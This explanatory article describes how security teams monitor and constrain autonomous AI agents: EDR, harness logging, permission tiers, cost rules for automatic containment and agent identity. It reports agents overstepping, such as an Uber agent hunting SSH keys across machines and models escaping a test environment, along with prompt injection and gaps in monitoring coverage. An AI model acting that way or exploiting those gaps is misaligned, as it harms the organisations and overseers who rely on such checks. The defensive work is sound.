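# Runtime monitoring of autonomous AI agents: how security teams supervise decisions made at machine speed

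## From watching computers to supervising agents

Runtime monitoring means observing a system while it operates to detect and correct unwanted behaviour. In computer security, this is the job of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. For decades SOCs watched computers, networks and the people who used them. Since about 2025 they have also had to watch AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that pursue a goal by planning and carrying out their own steps. An agent may take a new step every few seconds, while an analyst needs minutes at best to read an alert, investigate it and reach a decision. How much people can still decide under those conditions is an open question, which security teams are now working out in practice.

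### What a SOC does

MITRE is an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Its *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) defines a security operations centre (SOC) as a team, mostly of cybersecurity specialists, that works to prevent, detect, analyse, respond to and report on security incidents. Much of this work is handling data. Laptops, servers and network equipment constantly produce records, called telemetry, of events such as a program starting, a file changing or a machine connecting to an address. The SOC collects these records, adds context, such as whose laptop it is or whether anyone has reported the address before, and searches them for signs of an attack.

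When something matches, the software raises an alert, and an analyst has to work out whether it points to an intruder or to a colleague doing their job in an unusual way. According to *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025), a survey by a security researcher at Microsoft, the analyst then sorts the alert by urgency, looks up what others know about the threat, forms a hypothesis, compares evidence from several systems, and either escalates the case or dismisses it. Vinay describes short-staffed teams running several such investigations at once.

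One of the SOC's main tools is endpoint detection and response, or EDR. An endpoint is any device at the edge of a network, such as a laptop, a phone or a server. The White House's *M-22-01* (2021), a memorandum on EDR in the US federal government, defines it as continuous, real-time collection of endpoint data combined with rules-based automated analysis and response. A rule might forbid a word processor from starting a command-line program. If one does, the EDR software raises an alert and can immediately isolate the laptop from the network. This keeps a threat from spreading beyond the first machine, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *3.10 Baseline for Security*, which is guidance for American legal-aid offices. Security teams have therefore let software respond at machine speed for years, but only with predefined responses to predefined events.

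In 1980 James P. Anderson argued in *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* that audit trails could reveal misuse of computers. The customer he wrote it for compiled its audit trails every week or every month. According to the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective*, the US Navy paid the research institute SRI in 1985 to build a prototype, the Intrusion Detection Expert System, which was the first to combine rules with statistics on usual behaviour. A year later Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which many regard as the field's founding paper. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) still relies on rules and statistics, but the delay has fallen from weeks to seconds. Both methods work best where behaviour has a pattern, such as a clerk who logs in at nine or a program that does the same thing every night.

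### What an agent is

A language model on its own can only produce text. Engineers turn it into an agent by putting ordinary software, called a harness, around it. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the tools the model may use. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as read a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, the model uses the result to revise its plan, and the cycle repeats. One run of this loop, from the first instruction to the last action, is called a session.

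Programming assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor work this way. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Uber and academic partners, describes 302 test tasks designed to resemble office and programming work. The tasks took an average of 28.5 tool calls each.

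Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom described the distinguishing features of AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. Agents accept loosely specified goals, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and make long-term plans to reach them. Some start other agents to handle parts of the job. An agent can also take different actions in response to the same request, because the model's output and what it finds along the way both vary. This makes it harder to detect problems by comparing an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

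### A ticket, a key and a connection

Li and colleagues use an example to show how the SOC's task has changed. A user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent reads the SSH keys on the laptop, files that let their holder log in to other machines, and then sends a request out over the internet.

EDR records a file read and a network connection, both of which are routine on a programmer's laptop. If the user had asked the agent to register a login key with a new server, the same two records would have been expected. Only the user's request shows that they were out of place, since summarising a ticket doesn't require a login key. EDR has no record of that request, because the user typed it to the agent, inside the harness.

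Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that this gap makes it impossible to tell malicious agent behaviour from benign, because EDR can detect that something is wrong. *ADR* (Hu, 2026), the slides that presented the work at the MLSys conference, describes an agent at Uber that could not log in because a certificate had expired. Instead of asking the user to sign in again, it searched for credentials, found SSH keys and began to explore other development machines, setting off EDR alerts in the process. But an analyst cannot learn the reason for such behaviour from EDR, and the right response depends on the reason. If the agent followed instructions that an attacker hid in the ticket (prompt injection), the analyst needs to hunt for the attacker. If it overreached without an attacker, as in the Uber case, it needs tighter limits. If the user asked for exactly this, the analyst may need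 to talk to the user or do nothing. Uber responded by building its own monitoring system, which keeps the request together with the agent's actions.

### Agents the SOC watches and agents it employs

Staff in other departments use the agent in the ticket example, and the SOC's job is to notice when it does harm. Hu counts about 30,000 laptops and Linux development machines at Uber on which such agents may run. The agents often act under the identity of the employee who started them, so in the records they look like a trusted colleague with legitimate access who works extremely fast.

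SOCs also use agents themselves, which Vinay sorts into five generations. The earliest were chat assistants that could summarise an alert but could not look anything up. Later ones query logs and threat databases, or work in teams where one agent investigates and another checks its conclusions. The most ambitious are still largely prototypes. An analyst gives one an order such as "Investigate this breach", and it gathers the alerts, compares the evidence, drafts a report and, in some designs, plans how to stop the breach from spreading.

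If an agent that other staff use does damage, the SOC may notice too late. An agent that the SOC itself uses can do damage with the SOC's own powers. Vinay warns that if such an agent misreads the evidence, it could block production servers, change firewall rules or shut down services that the business depends on. His remedy is to give these agents read-only access by default and to require a person's approval for anything that changes a system. This is sensible, but teams want these agents because people are too slow for the attacks they face, and every approval slows the agents down.

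The two kinds also sometimes overlap. Uber's monitoring system passes suspicious sessions to an agent that investigates them, so one agent is judging the work of another.

### The exposure window

The time from a harmful action to the moment when somebody or something stops it is the exposure window. It has three parts:

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

In a hypothetical case, an agent that makes one tool call every two seconds begins deleting customer records it should have left alone. The monitoring software raises an alert after 30 seconds. An analyst opens it, checks what the agent was supposed to be doing, phones the database owner and decides after ten minutes to intervene. Cutting the agent off takes another ten seconds. In those 640 seconds, the agent has made 320 calls, 300 of them while the analyst was deciding. A human intruder typing one command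 every 20 seconds would have entered 32 in the same time.

Faster decisions would prevent more of the 320 calls than faster detection. Instant detection would prevent 15 of them, while an analyst who decided in one minute would reduce the total to 50. Software that decided in two seconds would reduce it to 21, but no person would have made a decision about this particular incident.

Using the number of calls to measure harm, as in the case above, assumes that every call does about the same damage. That holds for deleting records one by one, but not for leaking a key, where the first call does all of the harm and stopping the agent afterwards repairs nothing. The window then stays open until the owner replaces the key. Li and colleagues' system found hundreds of serious cases in which login credentials had left the company's network, often before an alert appeared. The team had the owners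 replace the credentials, then added a check that looks for secrets before a prompt reaches the agent.

### Three roles for a person

A person can stand in three different places relative to an agent, and the exposure window looks different from each.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. The exposure window is zero for any harmful action that the person recognises and refuses, but approvals take up the person's attention and slow the agent. If each approval takes ten seconds, a task of average length in the tests by Li and colleagues would need nearly five minutes of undivided attention. Hu reports that some users at Uber approve more than 50 actions in a session, by which point approval has stopped working as oversight.

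With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. SOCs have always worked this way, and so does the invented case. The person can influence only what happens after the exposure window. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace people's ability to monitor them.

The remaining role is to set limits before the agent starts. Someone decides which files and tools it can reach, which actions it may take freely and which ones need approval. That person can take a week to decide, and the agent's speed makes no difference, because a login key that the agent cannot read is as safe when the agent acts every two seconds as when it acts every two hours. The weakness is that a limit covers only what its author thought of, and people give agents loosely specified goals precisely because they do not want to think of everything.

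The six agencies recommend all three roles: approving high-impact actions, monitoring agents live with the ability to interrupt them, and setting boundaries on what agents may plan and do. They say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The agencies do not settle how far each role can be relied on, and a person may formally hold all three yet have little effect on what an agent does. Assessing a safeguard therefore means asking which of these roles it depends on and whether a person in that role still has real control.

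Uber has published more figures on its use of agents than most companies. According to Hu, the first agent session in its records took place on 15 December 2024. There were 100 sessions a day by 10 April 2025 and 10,000 by 28 October 2025, so the number doubled roughly every month. The figures for 2026 differ. Hu's slides give more than 200,000 sessions a day, while State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026) reported in August that Uber's chief technology officer had given a figure of more than 50,000. The two may count different things, and neither source explains the gap. Even the lower figure is five times that of October 2025.

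If a SOC had a person spend one minute on each session, it would need about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts with no breaks to cover 10,000 sessions a day. It would need 104 for 50,000 sessions and more than 400 for 200,000. Uber is an early and heavy user of agents, so few other companies will have session counts this high yet.

In *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, a post from August 2026, Uber reported that weekly requests to its agents had grown 9.4-fold since February and the number of people using them sevenfold. It also reported that automated agents, rather than people, start a growing share of sessions. These agents review code, repair failed builds or sort alerts for on-call engineers. No user is at the keyboard to approve tool calls in these sessions. People come in later to review the result or take over a case the agent has escalated.

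## Deciding which actions an agent may take without asking

The first limit to set on an agent is which actions it may take on its own. Suppose a SOC installs an agent to investigate its alerts and equips it to close alerts, block internet addresses, isolate laptops from the network, disable employees' accounts and shut down servers. Before the agent starts work, someone has to decide which of these actions need permission.

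### Four permissions

Three properties of an action matter to the decision. Impact is the harm the action does if it is a mistake. Likelihood of error is how often the agent will make that mistake. Reversibility is how quickly and completely somebody can undo the action. After judging these, the team can give each action one of four permissions. Under "act alone", the agent acts and leaves a record. Under "act and report", it acts and immediately tells a person, who can undo the action. Under "ask first", it waits for approval. Under "never", it does not have the ability to take the action.

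For the invented SOC, the sorting might come out like this:

| Action | Harm if it is a mistake | Undoing it | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Staff cannot reach one site | Minutes | Act alone |
| Isolate a laptop | One employee cannot work | Minutes, but the working time is gone | Act and report |
| Disable an ordinary account | One employee loses access to everything | Minutes | Act and report |
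| Disable an administrator's account | Services that run under the account may fail | Hours, if services have failed | Ask first |
| Shut down a server | Customers lose a service | Hours, and some lost business never returns | Ask first |
| Close an alert | An attacker may carry on unnoticed | Easy, but only if somebody looks again | Act alone for low-risk alerts, otherwise ask first |

Accounts have two rows because the harm depends on whose account it is. Servers would need several rows in a real company, since the same action can do far more harm to the payments system than to a test machine. A team therefore has to sort pairs of actions and targets, which requires knowing which machines matter.

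Closing an alert may be the most dangerous of the five powers, even though it changes nothing on any machine. If an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, the owner phones the help desk within minutes. A wrongly closed alert prompts no such call, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) notes that a closed alert may get no further review. Yet closing alerts is the main thing SOCs want agents for, so requiring agents to ask before closing each one would defeat the purpose.

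### What the agencies advise

The three properties come from the May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The six agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The four permissions simplify their next recommendations. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. Their examples of actions that need a person's approval are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until somebody has reviewed it, and prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges, which is a clear case for "never".

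The agencies have good reason not to let the agent decide when to ask, since an agent that has misread the evidence is likely to misjudge whether it needs help. They also want agents to stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. That helps only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, and the measurements of stated confidence described below give little reason to assume it can.

An organisation should then expand the agent's autonomy in stages, starting with little access, widening it as evaluations support the change, and taking access back after failures. The agencies say organisations should start by using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out most of what the invented SOC agent does, because security logs contain a lot of sensitive information.

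The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published the same month, leaves SOCs more room. The agency expects AI to run several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps for a given kind of incident) in parallel and at machine speed, while people keep the high-impact decisions. It would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible, and would require a person's approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". These rules conflict when the action is isolating a laptop, which is narrow, reversible and can be approved in advance, but also changes the machine's state. The lenient reading, which lets an agent isolate the laptop without asking, makes more sense because a playbook that couldn't change anything would not need to run at machine speed.

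In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI researchers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded on 24 July with a statement on the risks and benefits of agents. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defence and advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. It also said that higher-risk activities should have approval points, that people should be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary, and that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance grow.

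### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have also tried to put the whole range from manual work to full autonomy on one scale. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, define five levels, which they modelled on a standard for self-driving cars. Here is how the invented agent would behave at each of them:

| Level | Division of work | The SOC agent |
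|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | There is no agent |
| 1 | Software ranks alerts and suggests actions | It recommends isolating a laptop, and an analyst does it |
| 2 | Software starts routine responses but waits for approval of critical ones | It isolates an infected laptop but asks before isolating a critical server |
| 3 | Software carries out defined tasks and calls a person in exceptional cases | It blocks addresses and isolates laptops while an analyst supervises |
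| 4 | Software runs the whole response, and people audit it and set policy | It contains a ransomware attack and starts the recovery by itself |

*CAI Fluency* (2025) contains a competing scale for cybersecurity as a whole, also adapted from the driving standard. It runs from 0 to 5, and its author calls the top level aspirational. Level 4 means high automation on this scale but full autonomy on the one by Mohsin and colleagues, so a buyer told that a product has reached level 4 needs to know which scale is meant.

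The bigger difficulty is that a car does one job and a SOC agent does many. At level 2 in the table, the agent acts alone on laptops and asks about servers, so a single number already covers two permissions. Mohsin and colleagues recognise this and also assign autonomy to individual tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, they give blocking a known malicious address 0.8 to 1.0 and investigating an attack through an unknown flaw 0.1 to 0.3. Their formula for the figure is

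A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

where A is autonomy, C the complexity of the task, R its risk, T the analysts' trust in the system, and the two λ are weights. (In the rest of this section C means something else, the cost of a wrongful containment.) Suppose both weights are 0.5, and that shutting down the payments server scores 0.9 for complexity and for risk. With trust at 0.5, autonomy comes to 0.55, which is level 2. With trust at 0.95, it comes to 0.955, which is level 4. The server is as important as before and a mistake would cost as much, but the agent no longer has to ask. Trust of that kind can build up over a year in which the agent only ever handled laptops. The formula also has no term for reversibility. It works as a description of how teams come to delegate, but a SOC that set permissions with it would let a good record on small decisions pay for large ones.

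### How fast attackers move

The argument for letting an agent act without asking is that defenders have very little time. Security companies measure this as breakout time, which runs from an intruder's first entry to the first move to another machine. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the average for criminal groups fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of four minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports that this average was 29% shorter than in 2024, and that the quickest data theft took six minutes, down from almost four and a half hours a year earlier. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the fastest cases took 72 minutes from entry to data theft, a quarter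 of the previous year's time.

All three companies sell detection and response, so they gain if customers conclude that people are too slow. Their figures also come from incidents that they or their customers dealt with, which are not a random sample of attacks. The two averages are close, and "about half an hour" seems a fair summary for criminal break-ins. The record times are much less informative, since one company's fastest breakout is nine times faster than another's and the quickest thefts differ by a factor of twelve. CrowdStrike (2026) published newer figures in August, including one showing that China-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a public demonstration, but these describe the time before entry. They matter for how fast a company installs updates, but are little help in deciding whether an agent may isolate a laptop.

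An analyst who needs ten minutes can respond within half an hour if the alert comes early and someone is awake to read it, but nobody can respond in 27 seconds. ReliaQuest also describes a second group of attackers who stay hidden for a long time, and against them, taking an extra hour to think does little harm. When an alert arrives, the SOC often cannot tell which kind of attack it faces, and therefore how much speed matters.

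*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the time savings and drawbacks of automatic action in a simulated organisation of 200 people modelled on Google's published infrastructure. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When software acted on a language model's verdicts, they contained 17, in a median of 8.9 minutes. Reviews fell from 76 a day to 6. Of the 16 automatic actions a day, 2 affected harmless activity that resembled an attack.

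The automatic version was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. The error rate of one in eight would probably be higher in practice. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, and a real company of that size would see far fewer, so harmless activity would make up more of what the software acted on. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake does little damage.

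### The act-or-wait rule

A simple calculation shows which actions belong in the narrow set an agent may take without asking. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the extra damage an attacker does while the agent waits for a person, and C the loss from containing something harmless.

If the agent acts at once and the alert is false, the company loses C. If the alert is real, acting costs nothing extra, because the person would have ordered the same containment a little later. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × C. If the agent waits and the alert is real, the company loses D. If the alert is false, the person refuses and nothing happens. The expected cost of waiting is p × D. The agent should act at once if

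p × D > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an alert has an 80% chance of being real, and waiting for an analyst would cause $50,000 in extra damage if it is. The expected cost of waiting is then $40,000. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $2,000 in lost work, so the expected cost of isolating it is $400, and the agent should do so immediately. Wrongly shutting down the payments server costs $500,000, so the expected cost of shutting it down is $100,000, and the agent should ask first.

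Rearranging the rule shows that the agent should act when p is above C / (C + D). This threshold is about 4% for the laptop and about 91% for the payments server. At these values, a SOC should isolate laptops even when it expects to be wrong nine times out of ten. Employees might put up with a mistaken isolation once, but if it happened every week they would start to work around the security team. C therefore rises with repetition, so the low threshold does not justify isolating laptops freely.

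D also depends on how long the wait is. The wait may be ten minutes in the afternoon, with an analyst at the desk, and half an hour at three in the morning. If the damage triples with the wait, D is $150,000, the expected cost of waiting rises to $120,000, and under the rule the agent should now shut down the payments server without asking. A SOC in that position could give the agent different permissions at night, or pay for a night shift, which shortens the wait and keeps the decision with a person.

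Someone has to estimate these costs. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test in which a SOC agent must justify containment by weighing data security, availability and business continuity, and describe what would probably happen if nobody acted. In effect, the agent has to estimate C and D in words. A reviewer can check these estimates, but the people who run the payments system know much better than the agent what an hour without it costs. They can work out C before an incident and write it into the agent's permissions.

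### When the person can be wrong

The rule assumes that the person who is asked always decides correctly. To allow for mistakes, let r be the probability that the person approves containing a real attack, f the probability that they approve containing something harmless, and M the further damage if they wrongly refuse and the attack continues.

Waiting can now go wrong in three ways. The attack does damage during the wait, which costs p × D. The person may refuse to contain a real attack, which costs p × (1 − r) × M. Or the person may approve a wrongful containment, which costs (1 − p) × f × C. Acting at once still costs (1 − p) × C, if nobody undoes a correct containment afterwards. The agent should therefore act at once if

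p × [D + (1 − r) × M] > (1 − p) × (1 − f) × C

With a perfect reviewer, r is 1 and f is 0, and the rule is the same as before. Suppose instead that the analyst recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly approves 10% of false alarms, and that an attack left to run does another $1 million of damage. For the payments server, the left side is 0.8 × $150,000 = $120,000 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.9 × $500,000 = $90,000. The left side is larger, so the agent should now shut down the server without asking. If the analyst recognises 95% of real attacks, the left side falls to $80,000 and the agent should ask.

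A difference of five percentage points in an analyst's accuracy changes the result, so a SOC would have to know its analysts' accuracy very well to rely on this calculation. Reviewer errors always make asking less valuable, but that alone does not justify removing the reviewer. An analyst who is asked at night will often decide from the agent's own summary of the evidence, so the two may well be wrong about the same alerts. The result also depends on p, the probability that the alert is real. If p is 0.5 instead of 0.8, then with the less accurate analyst the left side is $75,000 and the right side is $225,000, which clearly favors asking.

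### How well anyone knows p

Some test results suggest that AI can estimate p reliably. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 alerts into real and false ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 96. On a second set of 35 alerts, they scored 97% and 89%, respectively. Newer models have since replaced both. But half of the alerts in the first set were real attacks, a much higher share than a SOC normally sees. The second set contained only five real attacks, and each model missed one.

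Tsegai and colleagues built a harder test. They replayed four days of recorded company data containing a multi-stage attack, and gave each agent one alert at a time along with tools to search the data for evidence. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. They tested five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Every design dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70%. The design that made the fewest checks did best.

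An analysis of the agents' steps shows why more checking did not help. When a search returned no records, the agents tended to take that as a sign the alert was harmless, although it could also mean they had searched in the wrong place. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when none of their searches found anything. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design changed 95 verdicts on review, 79 of which had been right.

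Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third decides. The system needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same model and alerts, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. An agent's design can evidently matter as much as its model. The researchers still recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

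When their improved system escalated an alert, it was right 95% of the time. That p holds only where attacks are as common as in the test, where 18% of the alerts were real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. In the test, the improved system wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would escalate about 117 harmless alerts for each real one at that SOC, and p would be less than 1%.

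With a p of 0.8%, the expected cost of waiting in the example above falls to about $400, while the expected cost of isolating a laptop rises to nearly $2,000, so the agent should not isolate even a laptop without asking. This calculation makes automatic containment look worse than it would be in practice, because many alerts in a real SOC are trivial and easy to dismiss, and a team can reserve automatic containment for the few types of alert that have usually turned out to be real. To identify those types, the team has to count how often each type was real in its own records. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise tells organisations to test AI tools in their own environment before relying on them, because vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough. Published research is little substitute, since only a small number of the 87 studies at the core of the survey by Ndichu and colleagues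 have evidence from working SOCs.

A SOC could also ask the agent how sure it is. Canale tested this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Two commercial models scored 0.25 and 0.18 on their stated confidence, so one of them did no better than always answering 50%. Some smaller models that Canale trained stated a confidence of 0.9 on every alert. Using an agent's stated confidence as p in the act-or-wait rule would give precise but poorly supported answers.

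For the rule, p has to be the probability that this particular laptop is part of the attack. The probability that some attack is happening can be close to 1 while the case for isolating a given laptop is weak. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 40 simulated incidents each, all involving a real attack. Whenever the models acted, they identified the true threat. But in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents, depending on the model, they also contained at least one thing that had no part in the attack. They made about four wrong containments for every ten right ones, and in many cases they had not first looked up trustworthy evidence about the machine or account. The scoring, which had no penalty for failing to contain an attack, does not explain the wrong containments, because the models did not know the scores.

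For closing alerts, the balance of harms is reversed, since an unnecessary review takes a few minutes and a wrong closure may lose the company its data. Canale found that a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also missed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Training can build a bad trade-off into the model. Canale rewarded a small model with 1 point for closing a false alarm and half a point for sending a real attack to review, and deducted 1 point for closing a real attack. Sending a false alarm to review earned nothing. If p is the chance that an alert is a real attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and reviewing it earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. The model is therefore rewarded for closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, a risk a security manager would not knowingly accept to avoid one review. In all six training runs, the model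 closed more attacks of unfamiliar types than it had before training, though Canale could not confirm that the rewards were the cause.

The same study tested a version of the last row of the permissions table. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the rest only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. In the first three simulations, the rules sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it dismissed four. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types its designer had used to tune the rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types. The agent's permissions hardly mattered for those other types, because most of the attacks raised no alert for it to close or act on.

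## Recording what an agent did and why

If an agent's actions aren't recorded, the SOC has nothing to search or base alerts on, however carefully it set the agent's permissions. The record also has to include the user's request, which EDR does not record. A company can collect these records in five places, each of which misses something.

### Five places to record

EDR records activity at the operating system, through which every program reaches files and the network. The agent's own logs are the session histories that coding agents save on the laptop. A gateway is a server that relays traffic between agents and their tools, or between agents and the model. A company can also add code to the harness that reports each request and tool call as it happens. The identity system checks logins and issues permissions.

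The last column of the table shows how each place applies to the Jira example, in which a user wanted a ticket summarized and the agent read the laptop's login keys and contacted an outside address.

| Place | Captures | Misses | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The request and the reasoning | The key being read and the connection, with no reason for either |
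| Agent's own logs | Request, stated reasoning, tool calls, results | What a program does once the agent has started it, and anything the harness leaves out | The whole sequence, if the harness wrote it down |
| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, with their details | Actions on the laptop itself, and usually the request | The agent fetching the ticket, but not reading the key |
| Harness | The same as the logs, but at the moment of each call | The same as the logs, and any product that has no place for added code | The attempt to read the key, before it succeeds |
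| Identity system | Who logged in, with which permission, and who granted it | What the account did afterwards | The login to Jira |

Researchers have tried to combine operating system records with the agent's logs because the two complement each other. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads the messages between agent and model on the machine itself, where they are unencrypted, and also records what the agent's programs do. It links an action to a model's reply using three clues: whether the agent started the program, directly or through another program, whether the program acted within half a second of the reply, and whether the reply contained the same file name or command. In three programming tasks, the tool slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

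The half-second clue doesn't help with an action that happens much later. If a user asks an agent to set up a nightly backup, the computer's scheduler runs the backup hours after the session has ended, and the scheduler does not descend from the agent. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *AgentLoupe* by labelling every file the agent writes with the conversation that led to it. Any program that later opens the file inherits the label. In their tests, this slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8%, and in two trial cases it led back to the right conversation. They have not measured how often a label gets lost or spreads to activity that has little to do with the agent, so an analyst should treat the link as a strong lead rather than proof.

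The agent's log can leave out a lot of detail. The security company Sysdig, which sells a product that combines agent logs with operating system records, says the operating system registers about seven processes for each action in an agent's log (Help Net Security, *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, November 2026). Most of these are presumably harmless, since a single command to build a program starts several others, but an investigator who has only the agent's log sees one line for all of them.

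### Uber's sensor

Uber builds its record from the agents' own logs. Li and colleagues describe its sensor as a small program on each employee's laptop. Once an hour, it opens the databases and files where Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep their session histories. It matches the scattered entries from each session and reconstructs the sequence: the user's request, the reasoning the model wrote down, each tool call with its details, and the result. It adds a list of the laptop's configured tool servers and installed software packages, so an investigator can see what the agent could have used. It then sends everything to Uber's central systems, where a detector searches the sessions for harm. A run takes 0.182 seconds on average, and Uber keeps the records for 13 months.

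The project's public code repository lists wider coverage than the paper. In production, Li and colleagues now collect from at least seven coding tools on macOS, Linux and Windows, and from internal automation and customer support agents. Each tool stores its history differently, so the sensor needs a separate reader for each one, and someone has to repair that reader whenever the vendor changes the format.

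Hourly collection limits what the SOC can do with the records. If events occur evenly through the hour, they wait an average of 30 minutes for the next run. The average task in Uber's tests took 28.5 calls, which would last 57 seconds at one call every two seconds, the rate in the example of the agent deleting customer records. The chance that an hourly run falls within those 57 seconds is 57 in 3,600, or 1.6%, so about 98% of the time the task would be over before any record of it left the laptop. An agent that kept going would make 900 calls during the average 30-minute wait.

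A person who depends on these records is therefore neither in the loop nor on it. They can replace a leaked key, tighten the agent's limits or talk to the user, but they cannot interrupt a short task. The sensor is quick enough to run every minute, which would take about 11 seconds of each hour, or 0.3%, and would cut the average wait to 30 seconds. But the central systems would then have to receive and analyse a steady stream of data, and the average task would still be half finished when its first records arrived.

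### The case against a gateway, and for one

A gateway would deliver its records immediately. Li and colleagues concede that it is easier to build, but argue against relying on one because it requires changes to the coding agents, does not work with streamed replies, and captures only part of what happened. It receives a tool call without the request that led to it or the state of the laptop that made it. They suggest that agents could send the original request and the reasoning with each call, in a new field of the Model Context Protocol.

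The second reason is an engineering problem that someone may solve. The third is more serious, but the proposed field would only partly answer it, because the harness would fill in the field and the gateway would be passing on the agent's own account. The gateway's advantage is that the agent does not run it, so its record of which calls went through is independent of anything the agent or its harness wrote. Uber's sensor collects much more about each session, but all of it comes from files that the harness produced, so a company that can afford both should have both.

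### Whose action was it?

A record of an action is of little use if nobody can tell who took it. Agents often log in as the employee who started them. If such an agent opens a Jira ticket, Jira records the employee's name, and an investigator cannot tell whether the employee or the agent opened it. The problem is worse when several agents share one account, because investigators can then trace even an obviously harmful action only to the group.

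Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments sent from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm cannot tell which happened from these two records, however carefully it reads them. It would need a further record, such as one of which program connected to the gateway, and would have to start keeping it before the email went out.

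The remedy is to give each agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers build every agent as a distinct principal (an account holder in its own right) with its own cryptographic keys. The organisation keeps a register of its agents, regularly compares it with the agents actually running, and refuses access to any key not on the list. Separate identities make the records readable and let a company give an agent fewer permissions than the employee who uses it. The agencies also warn that when several agents share a key, an intruder who steals it can pass for any of them, and the logs will look legitimate.

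An audit record has to name both the agent and whoever it acted for. Otherwise, an investigator may learn that "document agent 7" sent an email but not who asked for it. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, requires audit records to contain the agent's identifier, the person or system it acted for, the resource it used, the decision to allow or refuse, and a number that connects related records, according to API Evangelist, a website that follows software interface standards. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum list, as of September 2026, includes the action but not its details, so a compliant record could show that an agent sent an email without showing to whom.

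These rules are still being developed. An earlier text, *AI-Auth* (2026), already required a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists. Also in February, the US standards institute NIST (2026) asked companies in a concept paper how they identify, authorise and audit agents, and which standards they use. Most companies will have to choose their own scheme before the official ones are ready.

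### Who writes the log?

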